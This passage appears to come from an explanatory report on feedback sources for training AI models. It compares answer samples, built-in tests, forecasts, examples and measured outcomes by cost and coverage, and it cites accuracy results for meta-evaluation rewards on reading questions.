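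### Cost, coverage and slow outcomes

The kinds of evidence differ in cost and in which errors they expose:

| Evidence | Main cost | Errors it can expose | If outcomes are slow or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for 1% to 10% of questions | Obtaining the answers | Habits that affect many questions | Usable if some similar questions already have accepted answers |
| A test built into the problem | Finding suitable problems; each check is cheap | Answers that break the stated rules | Seldom available |
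| Forecasts compared with outcomes | A verified outcome for every response | Confident failures and unexpected successes | Has to wait for the outcome |
| A trusted example to copy | A good example for each task | Departures from the example | Usable if people agree on the example |
| Measured consequences | Sensors, time and the risks of acting | False beliefs about what actions cause | Needs early measurements as a substitute |

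If a problem has its own test, that test is usually the best choice, because a program can apply it to every answer with little effort. Answer keys made by running code are one such test, but they can't correct a misunderstanding of the task. For most other questions, a random sample of correct answers is the cheapest protection against a shared habit. RLME provides direct evidence that this can work, though only for one model on school mathematics.

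Outcomes are harder to use as feedback when they arrive slowly. If health advice takes ten years to show its full effect, an agent can't wait that long between updates. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of their actions, including the reward, and correct it as observations arrive. This could make learning much faster. But until the results arrive, a predicted reward is the system's own estimate, and training on it carries the same risk as training on other self-generated rewards. Early measurements such as heart rate reduce this risk only if they predict long-term health.

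When people dispute the outcome itself, more measurement may not settle the matter. A developer can sometimes replace the disputed question with a narrower one that has a clear standard, such as whether a document supports an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this with 1,600 reading questions. It combined the gold reward with an evaluator's judgement of whether the passage supported the answer. On a separate test whose passages contradict common knowledge, the combined reward led to 70.4% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the gold reward alone.

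The addition lowered average accuracy on new questions from the eight training collections to 57.0%, compared with 62.1% for gold rewards alone. On one collection, DROP, accuracy fell to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. A model trained this way may be more reliable at reporting the claims in a disputed document, but the training doesn't teach it whether those claims are true.
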